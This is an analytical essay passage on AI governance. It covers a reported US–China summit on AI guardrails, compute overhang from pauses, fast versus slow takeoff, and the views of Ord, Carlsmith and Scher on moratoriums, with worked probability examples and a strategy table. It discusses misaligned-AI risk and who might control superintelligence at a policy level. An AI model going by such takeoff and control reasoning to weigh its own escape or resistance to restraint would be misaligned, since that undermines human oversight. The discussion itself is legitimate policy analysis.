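Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI safety and talked about superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they also agreed that people should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Neither agreement, as reported, limits how fast companies may improve AI.

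Trump also told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that he opposed regulation that would stifle the technology. Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026) reports that he opposed "robust" regulation, while Hürriyet Daily News' *‘US opposes globalist regulation of AI’* (2026) gives the word as "globalist." If the word was "globalist," his position could still leave room for American laws or a deal with China alone. Days earlier, his government had moved to limit Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. That may slow Chinese developers, but it could also make a joint limit harder to negotiate.

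Ord expects leaders to become more willing to negotiate as the danger becomes visible. They now have to extrapolate to see why advanced AI might threaten them, but later they may only need to look at what existing systems can do. This argument works best if takeoff is slow, because in a fast one leaders might see the danger only weeks before it was too late to negotiate. Ord also doubts that either the United States or China could safely win a race. If China thought the United States was about to gain the power to disable its nuclear weapons, it would have a strong reason to attack first.

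The chance of a binding agreement is therefore small at present, but institutional work can be worthwhile without making one likely. Suppose it could raise the chance of an effective limit from 5% to 10%, and the limit would make a slow takeoff 30 percentage points more likely. The work would then move 1.5 percentage points of probability from a fast takeoff to a slow one. For someone 80% sure of a fast takeoff, the best share of effort to put into technical work would fall from 87% to 74%.

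### How a pause could make the takeoff faster

A pause could also make a fast takeoff more likely. If developers stop training larger models but factories keep making chips, computing power accumulates, and developers can use all of it at once when the pause ends. People in the field call this a compute overhang.

Suppose the supply of chips doubles every year and better algorithms cut the computing power needed for training to a third every year, so that effective computing power grows sixfold annually. If a two-year pause stopped only large training runs, effective computing power could jump 36-fold when the pause ended. If the pause also stopped research on algorithms, the jump would be fourfold, and if it stopped the growth in chips as well, there would be no jump.

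Ord takes this risk seriously and adds that many developers might crowd just below the limit, ready to race when it lifted. But he thinks a long moratorium could come to seem normal and discourage investors from paying for chips that nobody could fully use. If chips piled up anyway, governments could restrict the few companies that make essential chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues would allow monitored use of existing chips, and they acknowledge that a country that broke the agreement might therefore be able to build superintelligence quickly. Destroying the chips and factories might delay superintelligence by a decade or more, but would make the agreement harder to accept.

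Trying to slow AI is worth much less if it might backfire. Suppose a pause has a 60% chance of making a slow takeoff five percentage points more likely and a 40% chance of making it five points less likely. On average, the pause makes a slow takeoff one point more likely, which raises the chance of survival by 0.35 points, compared with 1.75 for a pause that reliably gained all five.

### The argument for starting early

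Some people would rather reach advanced AI soon and improve it gradually than delay it and risk a sudden jump. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* argues for this view, though its two writers didn't fully accept it. It argues that coordination is easier while only a few Western companies lead, and while developers need so much computing power that everyone can see who is building advanced AI. It also argues that a month during takeoff is more useful than a month before it, because researchers can study powerful systems directly and governments usually respond only to dangers they can see.

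One reader guessed that a six-month pause would shorten the takeoff by about three months, because computing power would keep growing during the pause. If so, the pause helps only if a month during takeoff is worth less than two months before it. Another reader thought that time during takeoff was worth ten times as much for alignment research as time before it. In that case, the pause would do far more harm than good.

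A third reader objected that companies can't simply choose a slow takeoff, because its speed depends mostly on the technology. What they can choose is whether to move faster now. This reader imagined two equally likely worlds:

| World | Survival if companies speed up | Survival if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment is hard and the technology allows a fast takeoff | 0% | 1% |
| Alignment is only tricky and unused computing power matters a lot | 50% | 5% |

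Speeding up gives an average survival chance of 25%, compared with 3% for holding back. The reader assumed that speeding up would help enormously in the more hopeful world, but it would still be the better choice if it gave only 7% survival there. This reasoning again focuses on the world where success is still possible, so it depends on the first world being almost hopeless whatever anyone does. If holding back raised survival in the first world from 0% to 50%, it would be the better choice.

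The case for starting the takeoff early has weakened. If the nearest Chinese company is only about six months behind, Western companies no longer have a secure lead. AI is also already speeding up AI research, so a slowdown now might give researchers more time to study powerful systems. But computing power could still build up during a slowdown, which is a good reason to limit chips and research along with training.

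### What the time is for

Carlsmith supports restraint and wants governments to have the means to slow or stop AI development. With enough political will, a large coalition that controlled computing power could probably hold dangerous AI back for at least a few years, but Carlsmith doubts that it could do so for decades. The main difficulty is that research on algorithms is much easier to hide than a data center. If the computing power needed for a given ability keeps halving every eight months, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. Catching up would take longer if progress slowed during the pause, and less time if AI researchers sped it up.

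Even a perfect pause has drawbacks, because people would wait longer for the benefits of safe superintelligence while still facing other dangers, such as engineered pandemics. Carlsmith estimates that delay is worthwhile if each year cuts the risk from misaligned AI by at least 0.1 to 1 percentage point. Early years of research could easily do that, but later ones might not.

Carlsmith is most worried that enforcing restraint between countries could concentrate power. A domestic regulator can approve a company's safety plans without building AI itself, much as aviation regulators approve aircraft without making them. Rival countries have no neutral body they all trust with their secrets, so they might merge their projects or let one dominant country enforce the rules. Scher and colleagues reply that without an agreement, between one and ten people might control superintelligence.

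Carlsmith argues that the safety community should not abandon technical work to campaign only for a ban. Unless a ban lasts for decades, someone has to make AI safe before it ends, and human researchers are scarce and slow. Carlsmith therefore wants any restraint to leave room for alignment research, including research by AI. Someone confident that only a ban lasting decades could save humanity would have reason to disagree, but Carlsmith sees no good basis for that confidence.

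Progress on alignment during a pause is roughly the research done per year multiplied by the number of years. This favors a fairly even split between technical and institutional work, as in the earlier example where the contributions multiply.

### Which strategy suits which world

Governments could manage the race in three broad ways. Under cooperative development, they would regulate companies, coordinate with other countries and encourage defensive uses of AI. Under strategic advantage, the United States and its allies would try to build advanced AI first and use their lead to control the danger. Under a global moratorium, countries would jointly stop development beyond a certain level. For someone who starts with no preference among them, the best choice depends on how hard alignment is and how soon advanced AI arrives:

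| Time until advanced AI | Alignment is fairly easy | Alignment is moderately hard | Alignment is very hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| A year or so | Moratorium | Moratorium | Moratorium |
| Up to 5 years | Strategic advantage | Strategic advantage or moratorium | Moratorium |
| 5 to 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development or strategic advantage | Moratorium, at least for the first ten years |
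| More than 20 years | Cooperative development | Cooperative development | Cooperative development |

If takeoff is slow, cooperative development looks better, because regulators and defenders have time to adapt. A fast takeoff favors seeking strategic advantage, since one country could gain a decisive lead, but pursuing it makes an arms race more likely and is hard to undo. A moratorium is most valuable when takeoff would otherwise be fast, but countries need time to negotiate one, so they would have to start before they could be sure it was necessary.

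The moratorium is also the hardest of the three to bring about, and a failed attempt could do more harm than no attempt if it slowed only the most careful developers. Cooperative development is the easiest to start and to change later. Governments could begin with reporting rules and shared safety standards, then tighten them into a moratorium if alignment proved very hard. Starting with a race and later persuading a rival to trust an agreement would be much harder.
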